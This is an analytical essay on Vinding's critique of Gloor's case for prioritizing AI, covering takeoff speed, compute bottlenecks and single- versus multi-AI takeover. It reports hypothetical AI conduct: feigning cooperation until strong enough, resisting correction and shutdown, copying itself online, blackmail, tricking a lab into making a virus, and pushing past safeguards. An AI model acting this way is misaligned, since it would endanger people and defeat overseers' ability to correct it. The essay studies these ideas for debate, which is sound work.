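# Magnus Vinding's critique of prioritizing artificial intelligence

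## The two essays and what they disagree about

In September 2018 the writer Magnus Vinding published *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a long critique of the view that people who want to do good should put artificial intelligence (AI) ahead of other causes. He was answering Lukas Gloor's 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. Vinding reproduced the body of Gloor's text and put his objections between the paragraphs. The exchange comes out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good and disagree about how much of both should go to AI.

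Vinding writes mainly about ethics, and *Reasoned Politics* is part of his three-book series on reducing suffering. Gloor worked at the Foundational Research Institute, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, which looks for ways to prevent suffering in the long-term future. Sotala and Gloor (2017), published between the two essays, examined superintelligent AI both as a possible source of vast suffering and as a possible means of preventing it.

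Gloor and Vinding both start from suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that prioritize reducing suffering over other aims. On the strictest of these views, no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering, while milder ones just give suffering more weight. People who hold these views worry particularly about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, for example through the spread of suffering minds into space. Gloor thinks that if an AI killed everyone and then filled space with lifeless machinery, the outcome would still be much better than one in which the machinery could suffer. Vinding does not dispute that ranking, but he disagrees with Gloor about what is likely to happen and what altruists can do about it.

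### Gloor's argument

Gloor defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, because the most intelligent agents in this sense are the most likely to shape the future. He uses "AI" to mean a machine with general intelligence, one that can do almost any task expertly.

He first argues that people could plausibly build such a machine this century. His main evidence is a survey by Müller and Bostrom of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. Gloor's own figure is lower than one might expect from the title of his essay: "above 15%", even on very conservative assumptions, for machines surpassing human intelligence this century. He allows that progress could stall. But he has a fallback in whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain's pattern of computation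 onto a computer. Engineers could run a hundred copies of the best AI scientists at high speed and set them to work on AI itself. So anyone who thinks superintelligence very unlikely ever to arrive must be confident that ordinary AI research will fail and that emulation will fail too, and Gloor sees no good grounds for confidence in either. (Superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for AI vastly smarter than human experts in virtually all respects.)

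Humans are not at the top of the scale either. Gloor imagines one with rats at 100, chimpanzees at 350, the average human at 500, Einstein at 750, and no upper end. In a footnote he offers another, with chimpanzees at 200, the average human at 245 and Einstein at 253, which gives more weight to innate ability and less to lifetime learning and tool use. He argues that evolution did not optimize for intelligence and was constrained by factors such as the energy a brain uses and the size of head that can fit through the birth canal. Engineers avoid most of these constraints. Signals travel millions of times faster in computer hardware than in brains, a computer can fill a warehouse, and anyone can copy or edit software. As an analogy, Gloor compares the peregrine falcon, which reaches 240 miles per hour, with rockets, which reach 36,373.

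Much of the later dispute is about how quickly AI will improve. Once AI systems can do AI research, each version can help build a better one, until the process meets physical limits or some other bottleneck. People call this feedback an intelligence explosion, and Gloor thinks it could take AI from below human level to far above it in well under a year. A jump from roughly human to vastly superhuman AI within about a year or less is called a fast takeoff, or "FOOM". As precedents, he cites agriculture and the printing press, which made further invention faster. He adds that a system might not need general intelligence to start the process, only skill at AI research. But he calls these arguments "speculative" and says some experts have good reasons to expect a slower takeoff lasting years or decades. He wants readers to consider both possibilities. He points out that even a transition of ten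 or twenty years would give governments and the public little time to prepare.

As Gloor defines intelligence, more of it makes a system better at reaching its goals but does not change them. His example, which he calls silly, is a superintelligent spam filter whose only goal is to minimize spam. It would conclude that the safest course was to take control of the planet and kill everything that might send spam. The filter could understand why people objected and still have no reason to stop. Gloor claims that this indifference is the default unless people put a lot of work into giving AI the right values. Researchers call that work alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Vinding gives roughly the same definition in *Is AI Alignment Possible?* (2018), though he thinks the problem is less well defined than it looks.

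Gloor also expects most AI designs to converge on four subgoals that help with almost any final goal: becoming more intelligent, keeping their present goals, staying in operation, and gathering resources. An AI with these subgoals would resist attempts to correct it, so its makers would have to get its goals right on the first try. It would see people as a threat because they might switch it off, and it might pretend to cooperate until it was strong enough not to need to. Gloor suggests that it could gain power by, for example, copying itself across the internet, making money online, blackmailing leaders, or tricking a laboratory into producing a deadly virus. He also thinks that AI systems, as engineers usually build them, tend to be maximizers. A maximizer that was 99.99% sure of success would spend a galaxy's computing power to reach 99.991%, whereas a person would settle for a good enough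 result.

Gloor argues that an AI seeking as many resources as possible would leave Earth to find them, and might create sentient workers for the job or simulate the evolution of life, with all its pain, many times over. A failed attempt to fill space with happy minds, or a war between civilizations, could also produce huge numbers of unhappy minds. His argument depends on machines being able to suffer, which he thinks several leading theories of mind allow. He concludes that unless we are very confident that machines cannot suffer, we should expect most future suffering to occur in scenarios where superintelligent AI colonizes space.

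Finally, Gloor argues that altruists who want to influence the far future need something that lasts, as the US Constitution has. He calls AI "the ultimate lever" because a superintelligence would protect its goals more carefully than any society protects its laws. It might stay in control for millions or billions of years. In a world without such an AI, he argues, whatever altruists achieve would "dilute" as institutions change or collapse. His case for prioritizing AI combines this stability of goals with the high stakes.

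His recommendations for altruists are rather mild. He says not everyone should think about AI scenarios or do technical work on alignment. He leaves open whether targeted or broad efforts work better, and tentatively proposes, among other things, raising awareness of suffering-focused ethics, discrimination against animals and the suffering of "weird" minds. He also says early on that the AI he has in mind could be spread over several interacting systems.

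### What Vinding disputes

Vinding opens his critique with two theses. He does not find Gloor's main argument plausible, and he thinks altruists may not have considered the opportunity cost carefully enough, meaning the good that the same time or money would have done if spent on the best alternative. The second thesis does not depend on the first, since someone could accept Gloor's whole forecast and still believe that an hour of other work prevents more suffering, perhaps because AI is hard to influence. Vinding reasons this way in a later post, *Thoughts on AI pause*, where he argues that other work might do more good than campaigning to halt AI development, even if a pause were desirable and achievable. But he spends most of the 2018 critique attacking the forecast, and he does not estimate what the alternatives are worth.

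Vinding traces the disagreement over the forecast partly to facts but more to concepts, above all "intelligence", a word he thinks Gloor uses in two senses. He also accuses Gloor of switching between two meanings of the conclusion, "prioritize AI". If it means only that altruists should care about a future dominated by some kind of information technology rather than the biological human mind, Vinding more or less agrees, but says the advice hardly differs from telling people to care about the long-term future. He rejects a much narrower picture, in which a single system improves very quickly, takes over the world and keeps one goal forever.

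This is partly right. Gloor does allow for AI distributed over several systems, but this possibility has little effect on his argument once he reaches the subgoals. From there on he writes of one AI gaining a decisive advantage over all competition, and in a footnote he says there is a strong case for concentrating on outcomes where a single power has no rivals left. His hedge about slow takeoff is somewhat easier to reconcile with this scenario, since a system could in principle gain such an advantage over twenty years as well as over one, though Vinding thinks that is unlikely.

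Vinding means the "perhaps" in his title seriously. He says that AI "undoubtedly poses many serious risks", and near the end he grants that Gloor's scenario could reasonably get "some priority, even significant priority", alongside many others. He objects to ranking it above everything else. He wants more basic research into what altruists should work on, and doubts that anyone can yet be confident of having found the best thing. The two men are closer still on practical measures, since Vinding accepts nearly all of Gloor's proposals. He thinks that spreading concern for suffering matters even more if people, and not a rogue AI, end up settling space.

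Gloor and Vinding disagree about how much weight one family of scenarios should get. This is hard to settle by showing that the scenarios are possible or uncertain, because Vinding already concedes that they are possible and Gloor concedes that they are uncertain.

### Dates, later changes and reception

The Center on Long-Term Risk page lists Gloor's essay as written in November 2016 and last updated in August 2019, though a bibliography entry dates it 7 December 2016. In January 2018 Gloor added a passage on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned Go, chess and shogi from their rules alone and become superhuman at each in less than a day. Vinding's critique, dated 18 September 2018, quotes that passage, so he was working from the 2018 text.

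Gloor therefore had a chance to respond in the 2019 update, but the present wording differs little from what Vinding quotes, and Gloor doesn't answer him in any of the differences. The text now uses the institute's new name, and Gloor writes that AI in space would multiply computation "for good or for evil" and that there would probably be happy minds as well as suffering ones. In a sentence missing from Vinding's quotation, Gloor also observes that humans, as the most intelligent animals, completely dominate the others. If anything, this repeats the link between intelligence and power that Vinding disputes. Gloor comes closest to a rebuttal in a footnote, arguing that AI would colonize space faster and more efficiently than people with less developed technology, but this is not a reply, since the footnote's number already appears in the passage Vinding quotes.

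Vinding opens by rejecting the claim that altruists can expect the "largest positive impact" from a focus on AI. He puts that phrase in quotation marks, but it appears neither in the paragraphs he goes on to quote nor in Gloor's current text. It seems a fair enough summary of "the ultimate lever" and of a title that tells altruists to prioritize AI, but it is blunter than anything in the essay's conclusion.

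A search turned up no published reply by Gloor. Other people discussed the critique on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. In *How much EA analysis of AI safety as a cause area exists?*, richard_ngo (2019) asked how thoroughly the movement had examined the case for working on AI. The user antimonyanthony suggested Vinding's essay, disagreeing with its conclusion but calling it one of the most thoughtful analyses on that side. Vinding replied that he too supported the Foundational Research Institute's approach to s-risks from AI, and that the issue was what share of resources such work deserved. The researcher Wei Dai was less persuaded and questioned Vinding's expectation that many competing agents, rather than one or a few, would determine the future.

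The following spring, *What are the key ongoing debates in EA?* (richard_ngo, 2020) collected examples. A user called eFish suggested the importance of AI safety work and cited Gloor's and Vinding's essays to represent the debate. This was one person's judgement, and the answer had a score of 12, compared with 72 for the most popular suggestion.

In the 2019 discussion, antimonyanthony wrote a summary of the critique, which Vinding called "fairly fair." Vinding then reduced his case to two equivocations he saw others making. First, he wrote, people move from caring about futures that AI controls to caring about writing safe software. He compared this to inferring from an interest in futures that humans control that we should mainly write safe human genomes. Second, he wrote, they equate advanced cognitive abilities with the ability to achieve goals in general.

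## What "intelligence" means and how fast machines can improve

Before he answered Gloor, Vinding had argued in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016) that people could not think clearly about the future of AI until they were clearer about what "intelligence" meant. Early in the book, he drops the word and writes about the ability to achieve goals instead.

### Two meanings

Gloor also defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Vinding's main objection is that Gloor then argues as if intelligence meant only cognitive ability, or what a brain or a program can work out apart from its tools and surroundings. The ability to achieve goals includes those tools, as well as institutions.

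Vinding separates the two by imagining that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would go no faster, their power plants would produce no more energy, and their machines would waste just as much of it. He grants that cleverer people might improve these things sooner, but he thinks they would run into limits that have little to do with brains. He makes a similar point about how humans came to dominate the planet. Long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many neocortical neurons as we do, but they have no hands. Humans also needed an upright walk, vocal cords and, later, many tools, and Vinding thinks we would be almost helpless without any one of them.

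The charge works best against Gloor's claim that any agent has reason to make itself more intelligent, because intelligence helps it reach its goals. This is a tautology if "intelligence" is meant in the broad sense, but in the narrow sense it is a substantive claim about how to spend resources. Vinding doubts that the narrow claim is generally true, since longer teeth or stronger muscles were often more useful in evolution than greater intelligence. The evolutionary evidence is weaker than he suggests, though, because engineers avoid most of the costs that kept brains small.

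Gloor needs an extra premise, that a system with far more cognitive ability than people would also become far better at achieving goals. Vinding shows that this premise needs an argument, but he doesn't show that it is false. Gloor gives it some support with his list of ways an AI could gain power, since making money online or deceiving a laboratory mostly takes skill and an internet connection. The IQ example is a poor test of the premise because everybody in it becomes cleverer at once, and Gloor is interested in comparative ability. If only one company's staff had an IQ of 200, they would have the same cars and power plants as their competitors and would probably still beat them. Beating all their competitors combined would be much harder, and Gloor's takeover scenario requires something like that.

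Vinding sees the same problem with the term "human-level AI". The survey that Gloor cites defined it as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. But professions change: two centuries ago nearly everyone farmed, and as machines take over today's jobs, people will move to work that machines can't do or that customers want a person to do. A machine could therefore do most of today's jobs and still lack many human abilities. This is a fair criticism of the survey, but it matters less for Gloor's argument, which depends on a machine being very good at AI research and at a few ways of gaining power.

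### Efficiency and chess

Vinding also argues there is less room for improvement than people think. He puts most of our machines and energy technology at 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency physics allows. A machine at 15% can double its efficiency about 2.7 times before reaching 100%, and one at 40% only about 1.3 times. So he is roughly right that efficiency "cannot be doubled more than a couple of times".

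But this limit applies only to efficiency, since people can always build a second power plant. Vinding answers that building takes energy, materials and other machines. That is true, and it limits how fast the number of machines can grow, but it is little evidence about how large that number can get.

The limit doesn't carry over to software either. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or more than nine doublings. But they expect some parts of AI software to reach a ceiling soon. For instance, code that already runs at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two.

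Vinding's other example is chess. The Elo system rates players by their results against each other. A beginner is rated around 800, Magnus Carlsen reached a record 2882, and Vinding cites estimates of about 3600 for the best possible machine. Carlsen would then be 2,082 points above the beginner and only 718 below that estimated maximum. Vinding suspects that many complex abilities follow this pattern, especially those that evolution shaped us for, such as dealing with other people.

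Whether 718 points is a small gap depends on the measure. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, a player rated D points above an opponent should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game. For D = 718 this comes to 0.984, so the perfect machine would take about 98 points from a hundred games and Carlsen would get perhaps three draws. That is close on the rating scale and hopeless in a match. (Engine rating lists already put the strongest programs somewhat above 3600. This doesn't refute the estimate, because engines earn those ratings mainly against other engines, and points from separate pools of players aren't directly comparable.)

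The formula can also be applied to AlphaZero, the game-playing program Gloor cites as a sign of rapid progress. Vinding says it was clearly better than earlier programs but "not an enormous leap". In chess it won 28 of 100 games against the program Stockfish and drew the other 72, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Its 60–40 result in Go corresponds to about 70. But in shogi it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8, a lead of about 400 points, which looks like a large leap. Vinding is more convincing when he says that the famous day of training came after decades of work on hardware and algorithms.

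### Machines that improve machines

Vinding's main objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion is that machines have long helped to improve machines without causing one. He credits the point to the writer Ramez Naam, who gives the example of Intel, where engineers use computers built on existing chips to design the next ones. Vinding adds that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed fairly steady and even declined a little.

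He explains this by saying that brainpower is only one input among many. He doubts that Gloor's team of copied AI scientists could have come close to halving the time it took to build the hardware that AlphaZero ran on, because somebody would still have had to mine, refine, ship and assemble the materials. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding reduces the question of whether intelligence can explode to whether the economy can. He accepts that world economic growth has sped up sharply in the past, but thinks recent trends, particularly in hardware, give some reason for doubt.

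The best reply is that machines have so far assisted human researchers, and that replacing the researchers could change how the whole process behaves. Cunningham and colleagues agree with Vinding that feedback loops are nothing new, but in their models the outcome depends on how strong the loop is. Suppose a technology gets 1% better while the number of researchers stays the same. Growth gradually slows if the pace of further improvement rises by less than 1%, and keeps accelerating if it rises by more. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the figure has been well below 1%, so steady progress has required more and more research effort. Intel's feedback loop is therefore real but too weak to keep growth accelerating on its own.

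Machines already help build better machines, and AI research may add a second feedback loop, in which more capable AI finds better algorithms that make AI more capable still. If the two loops together exceed the threshold, progress keeps accelerating, even though neither loop exceeds it alone. The long history of machines helping to build machines is mostly evidence about the first loop, so it is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than Vinding supposes.

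Economists often express the same condition in terms of "returns to R&D". *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains that returns are 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the software's efficiency, and 2 if doubling the number quadruples the efficiency. Once AI does all the research, better software amounts to more researchers, so progress speeds up if returns are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* borrows the names "foom" and "fizzle" for these outcomes.

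But "foom" in this sense need not be fast. In an example with invented numbers, software quality A improves at a rate proportional to A^0.6 × L^0.6, where L is research labour, and AI does all the research, so L rises in proportion to A. The returns are 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5, well above the threshold. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take 5.2, 4.5 and 4.0 months, and with no physical limits quality would become infinite in just under four years. In the first year, though, the software gets only about 4.5 times better, compared with 4 times if every doubling took six months. So someone could accept that an intelligence explosion is coming and still reject Gloor's jump to vastly superhuman AI in well under a year.

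Researchers who take an intelligence explosion seriously expect much faster progress than the gradual change as usual that Vinding describes. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that full automation of AI research could set off such an explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson estimates that it would probably (about 60%) produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, from better software alone. He puts the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at only about 20%. He describes these estimates as guesses.

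### Scarce computing power

Gloor had suggested that AIs doing research would have an advantage because they never need to sleep. Vinding replied that computers often run simulations at full capacity while human researchers are asleep or at lunch, so computing power already limits the research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turned this into a question that data might answer. AI research uses both thinking and computing power for experiments. If the two are substitutes, more thinking can make up for scarce computers, for example through better-designed experiments, so an explosion is at least possible. If they are complements, good ideas go untested for lack of computing power, and a million extra AI researchers achieve little. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as algorithms improve that a fixed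 team of humans could set one off unaided. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

To find out which case holds, they looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in these years, and they measured how far each company shifted from staff to computing in response. They expressed this as an elasticity of substitution, where a value above 1 means the two are substitutes and a value below 1 means they are complements. Their baseline model gave 2.58. But large AI models need large experiments, so they also tried a version that counts how many experiments a company can afford to run at close to the size of the biggest models. This gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would make staff and computing almost perfect complements.

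The data can't settle the matter, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The definitions may differ, and assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio was constant, because the method depends on changes over time. But a shift in the ratio over the decade could badly distort the second result.

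Human labour could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all have to get done. Making AI cheaper to run helps with the tasks it can already do, while making it more capable reduces the share that only humans can do. If AI still can't do a few essential tasks, a huge supply of cheap AI labour won't increase total research output much.

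These models mostly hold the supply of computers fixed to isolate the effect of software, but that supply is growing. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the total stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Vinding wrote in 2018 that hardware progress showed signs of tailing off and that the growth of the best supercomputers was slowing. The growth in AI chips has not followed the gentle decline he described, though Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital may slow it.

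### AI research in 2026

AI progress since the critique offers a partial test of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. This length doubled every four months in METR's original plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error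 in the human times could raise or lower the task lengths by a factor of 2.3.

AI still does worse where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* documents a clear acceleration on several measures since the first reasoning models in 2024, with the caveat that most of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics. These findings support Vinding's 2018 observation that AI's impressive results came from trial and error with readily accessible feedback.

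AI companies now use AI for much of their own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided. The results were very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

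Cunningham and colleagues think that uneven help of this kind is likely to produce "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, and less where it takes many, as in designing new model architectures. If overall progress depends on both kinds of work, a spurt driven by the first kind will stall unless AI also starts to speed up the second.

All this help does not necessarily make research as a whole much faster, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use. METR tried to estimate the overall effect at Anthropic and, according to Newsroom America, concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Outsiders cannot easily judge this figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most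 informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated how close this brings AI to an intelligence explosion, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, but it has been rising lately, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. In September 2026, Vinding was still right that machines improving machines had not produced a runaway process, but the margin was much smaller than his argument would suggest.

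Some of Vinding's statements about what computers can't do are out of date. In 2018 he listed having meaningful conversations with people and learning fast from a few examples, and language models now do both. He also listed experiencing feelings, which remains an open question, and noted that many service jobs require a real human body, which is still true. His expectation that machines would overtake people one task at a time has held up well, although this has happened much faster than he seems to have anticipated.

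Growth in the wider economy fits Vinding's view best. World output was growing by roughly 3% a year in the mid-2020s, much as in earlier decades, and at that rate it takes more than twenty years to double. Cunningham and colleagues reconcile this with rapid progress in AI by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. They show that the narrow abilities could accelerate alone for some time. Their distinction is close to Vinding's own between cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals. But the two kinds of ability are connected, because an AI company that earns more from its models can buy more chips and data for the next ones, and this is already happening.

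## Whether one AI could take over, and whether alignment needs altruists

In Gloor's main scenario, AI research advances quickly and one system gets so far ahead of everyone else that nobody can stop it from taking over the world. Fast progress alone would not put one system in charge, and Vinding thinks such a takeover is extremely unlikely, even by a system much cleverer than any human.

### One system against everyone else

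Vinding argues that such a system would have to compete with human civilization and all its machines, which together are far more capable than any single expert. He says this civilization is already a superintelligence in one sense of Gloor's term. A rogue AI, meaning one that pursues its own goals outside human control, would have to overpower this civilization in a world where people designed the technology, laws and politics to serve themselves.

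Computers also depend on this world more than animals do. Bodies heal themselves, but repairing a computer takes specialized tools and people spread across the global economy, and Vinding sees little incentive for anyone to change that. He therefore rejects the mathematician I. J. Good's claim, quoted by Gloor, that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. The machine would have to either replace much of the economy or somehow seize the existing infrastructure without wrecking it.

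The AI would also have rivals with similar tools. Gloor lists ways in which it could gain power, and Vinding asks why one system should be much better at any of them than other AI systems, or than people with specialized software. Defenders could build programs to overpower rogue machines, perhaps using more information and training than those machines had. He thinks one team's software is unlikely to far surpass its competitors' in every area, let alone the rest of the economy combined. He compares such a sudden lead to a Bugatti appearing in the Stone Age, when the laws of nature allowed such a car but nobody could have built one.

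Vinding says Gloor's reasoning does not show a greater than "say, one in a thousand" chance that an AI will improve itself until it can overpower civilization and control the future. This figure is a rough judgement of how much Gloor's argument supports, and Vinding doesn't derive it from anything. He says repeatedly that people should still worry about unlikely disasters.

Vinding sets the bar too high when he asks the AI to outdo civilization as a whole. A group that seizes power in a country doesn't need to be more capable than everyone else there combined, because most of them never act together against it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Brian Tomasik, who also writes about reducing suffering, describes a less demanding route: an AI could become a useful product that many people install, then look for a way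 to take control. Tomasik thinks even a human-level system might manage this without a fast takeoff if it could copy itself across the internet.

This still doesn't explain why other AI systems wouldn't stop one AI from taking over, which is the stronger half of Vinding's argument. Tomasik thinks several comparable systems might keep a balance of power for a while, but he finds a single ruling power plausible in the long run because an AI, unlike a human king, could reprogram its servants to want to obey it. Vinding's argument about rivals is therefore more convincing for the early years of advanced AI than for the centuries after.

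In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to, even if it were technically easy. Gloor's list of subgoals suggests one possible reason. He expects an AI to want both to become more intelligent and to keep its present goals, but an AI that can't be sure its improved successor will share those goals has to choose between the two. This conflict is more of an obstacle to a runaway process that the AI starts by itself than to improvements made by a company.

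### Many systems that trade with each other

The main reply to Vinding predates the critique and is Kaj Sotala's January 2017 review, in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, of *Reflections on Intelligence*, where Vinding had already made much of the same case. Gloor's institute funded the review, but Sotala was generous, calling Vinding's version of the argument the most compelling he had found.

In the book, Vinding observes that thirty humans without inherited knowledge and tools would have about as little control over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees. Humans are powerful because millions of them cooperate and build on what earlier generations learned. An AI equal to one person would therefore achieve little alone, and its easiest way to get more done would be to work peacefully with human society. It would also have a lot to learn, because much of the economy depends on tacit knowledge, which nobody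 has written down. Vinding's examples include knowing how to turn the right knobs and handles on an oil rig.

Sotala replies that tacit knowledge is essentially pattern recognition, which AI was rapidly getting better at. AI needs data to learn the patterns, but businesses that profit from AI will collect the data and rearrange their work to suit it. For example, after DeepMind's software made Google's data centres 15% more power-efficient, DeepMind's head said the company might ask for extra sensors where the software lacked information. Amazon already stored goods in an order that made little sense to people, while a computer told the workers where to go. If a warehouse is rearranged in this way, an AI may never have to learn how people used to run it.

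This is a good answer for work that companies can measure and reorganize. It is weaker for the oil rig, where somebody or something still has to turn the handles, but an AI could pay people for that. Sotala thinks there is a plausible scenario in which advanced AIs do best at first by trading with humans, but later could trade mostly among themselves and have little use for people. If digital minds think a thousand times as fast as people, a task that takes one of them an hour would take a human about six weeks. This scenario is a collective takeoff, in which many AI systems together outgrow human society although none could do so alone.

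Vadim Kosoy, commenting on the review, was less willing to rule out one AI taking over. He argued that a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its population, because communication and coordination take effort, so one AI might be more capable than all of humanity. It would also start with everything humanity had learned. Kosoy added that nobody knows how intelligence scales, which limits how confident either side can be.

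Sotala took the economic part of his argument from the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, who gives the numbers in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009). Hall assumes that about 30,000 researchers are improving AI at the pace of Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing. One human-level AI working on itself would add almost nothing to their progress. It would do far better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. Learning to design its own chips wouldn't help, because Intel would be getting better at chip design too. Hall finds that a solitary AI falls behind the market even if it spends all its resources on improving itself, and even if AI research needs only a hundredth as many people as he assumed.

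Hall then imagines that all 30,000 researchers resign and use their salaries to rent computers for 30,000 AI replacements. If hardware and software both improve at the rate of Moore's law, this workforce grows about 3.3-fold a year and is equivalent to some 5 billion people after a decade. Hall calls this an upper bound, but he assumed a fixed budget, and AI companies have greatly increased theirs. The stock of AI chips has been growing about as fast as Hall's workforce, according to the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, not counting gains from better software. Many of those chips are used to serve customers rather than to do research, so the two rates aren't quite comparable, but Hall's figure no longer looks like an upper bound.

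Hall's calculation supports Vinding's claim about a single system but makes it much less reassuring. Even if no single AI ever outdoes civilization, civilization could come to consist mostly of AIs. In a passage that Sotala quotes, Hall warns that people could not oversee such a community in real time. Vinding's figure of one in a thousand does not cover this outcome, because it applies to a single system.

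Vinding can accept much of this. In a later post on futures dominated by AI, he says that fast growth, if it comes, is considerably more likely to resemble a whole economy of machines growing together than one system pulling ahead. He suggests that altruists could influence such an economy through institutions and social values, which affect many agents at once. This is consistent with his practical advice not to bet on the goals of one machine, but it implies that human control is much less secure than the 2018 critique might suggest.

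The distinction between one AI and many is also less clear than either side assumes. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) argues that anyone who can build a human-level machine can build one that emulates the whole scientific community. A company could own such an emulated community and give every member the same goals. Vinding's point about rivals would then apply to other companies, and the number of AIs inside each one would hardly matter.

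### The spam filter and the chess robot

In Gloor's example, a superintelligent spam filter decides to take over the planet to prevent spam. Vinding thinks this would be a very bad plan for a spam filter. An agent that can't predict everything has practical reasons to consider what people want and avoid causing chaos, even if it doesn't care about them. These reasons apply as long as people can stop it. But Gloor expects an AI in that position to fake cooperation until it is strong enough to take over, and the same reasons would lead it to do so.

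Vinding also thinks engineers will find it harder to create the ability to take over the world than to instil the right goal, the opposite of what the story assumes. He notes that earlier versions of AlphaZero all had the goal of winning at Go, and that the hard part was making them good at it. He claims only that the abilities needed to take over the world are extremely difficult to create, not that goals are always easy to instil.

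Go is an unusually favourable example, though, because its rules settle exactly who has won, and no such rules settle whether an assistant has done what its user would have wanted. The difficulty of creating the abilities also mainly delays a dangerous system and doesn't make its goals easier to get right. Vinding's best point here is that engineers will add abilities gradually and can direct each one as it comes, which will work if the mistakes are visible at the time.

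Vinding makes a related objection to Gloor's claim that people must get an AI's goals right on the first try. He argues that no very capable system could appear without many slightly weaker test versions, so it is unclear what would count as a "first try". This argument is convincing for ordinary faults, which engineers can find and fix in the weaker versions. The best reply is that there will still be a first system able to resist correction. If earlier systems behaved well only because they expected to be caught misbehaving, their behaviour is poor evidence of how this one will behave. Engineers may get very few tries at making such a system safe, even if gradual progress gives them many tries at most other problems.

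Both the spam filter example and the first-try argument assume an AI that directs all its abilities towards one goal. Vinding sees no good reason to expect this of future software. Most programs do their own job well, and he thinks it would be extremely hard to make a large collection of abilities persistently serve some perverse aim. But a system without a single overriding goal can still be dangerous if it pursues its current task so persistently that it tries to get past safeguards like any other obstacle, and customers will pay for agents that keep trying when a task is difficult.

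The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that a robot whose supreme goal was to play good chess would try to gather resources and protect that goal. Vinding replies that the robot would need an enormous number of other abilities to do this, or even to see why it should. Some of these abilities would have subgoals, such as keeping the whole system running. If chess got in the way, these subgoals might displace the supreme goal. Vinding thinks people are also systems of competing drives, and that what we call our ultimate goals are the drives that usually win.

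A defender of Omohundro could say that a sufficiently capable robot would foresee its subgoals displacing its original goal and guard against it. But if Vinding is right, the robot would come to want to preserve itself for its own sake, which is no safer for anyone in its way. Subgoals could also displace a good goal that careful designers had installed, so alignment would be harder than Gloor thinks. Vinding's objection is a bigger problem for Gloor's claim that an AI's lasting goals make it "the ultimate lever", because if subgoals can take over, altruists who set an AI's original goals may not have set its later ones.

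### Who will do the work

Gloor thinks AI will be indifferent to human welfare unless people put in a lot of work. Vinding replies that we should expect them to, since programmers already spend their time trying to make software do what they intend, and markets reward them for it. He therefore asks how much difference altruists would make to work that others will do anyway, and how they could best contribute. He does not say in the critique that alignment is intractable.

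He worries more that this work will succeed only for humans. AI that faithfully serves a society with factory farms would probably disregard other animals too, with consequences that Vinding calls catastrophic. It would not be a solution for someone who wants to reduce all suffering.

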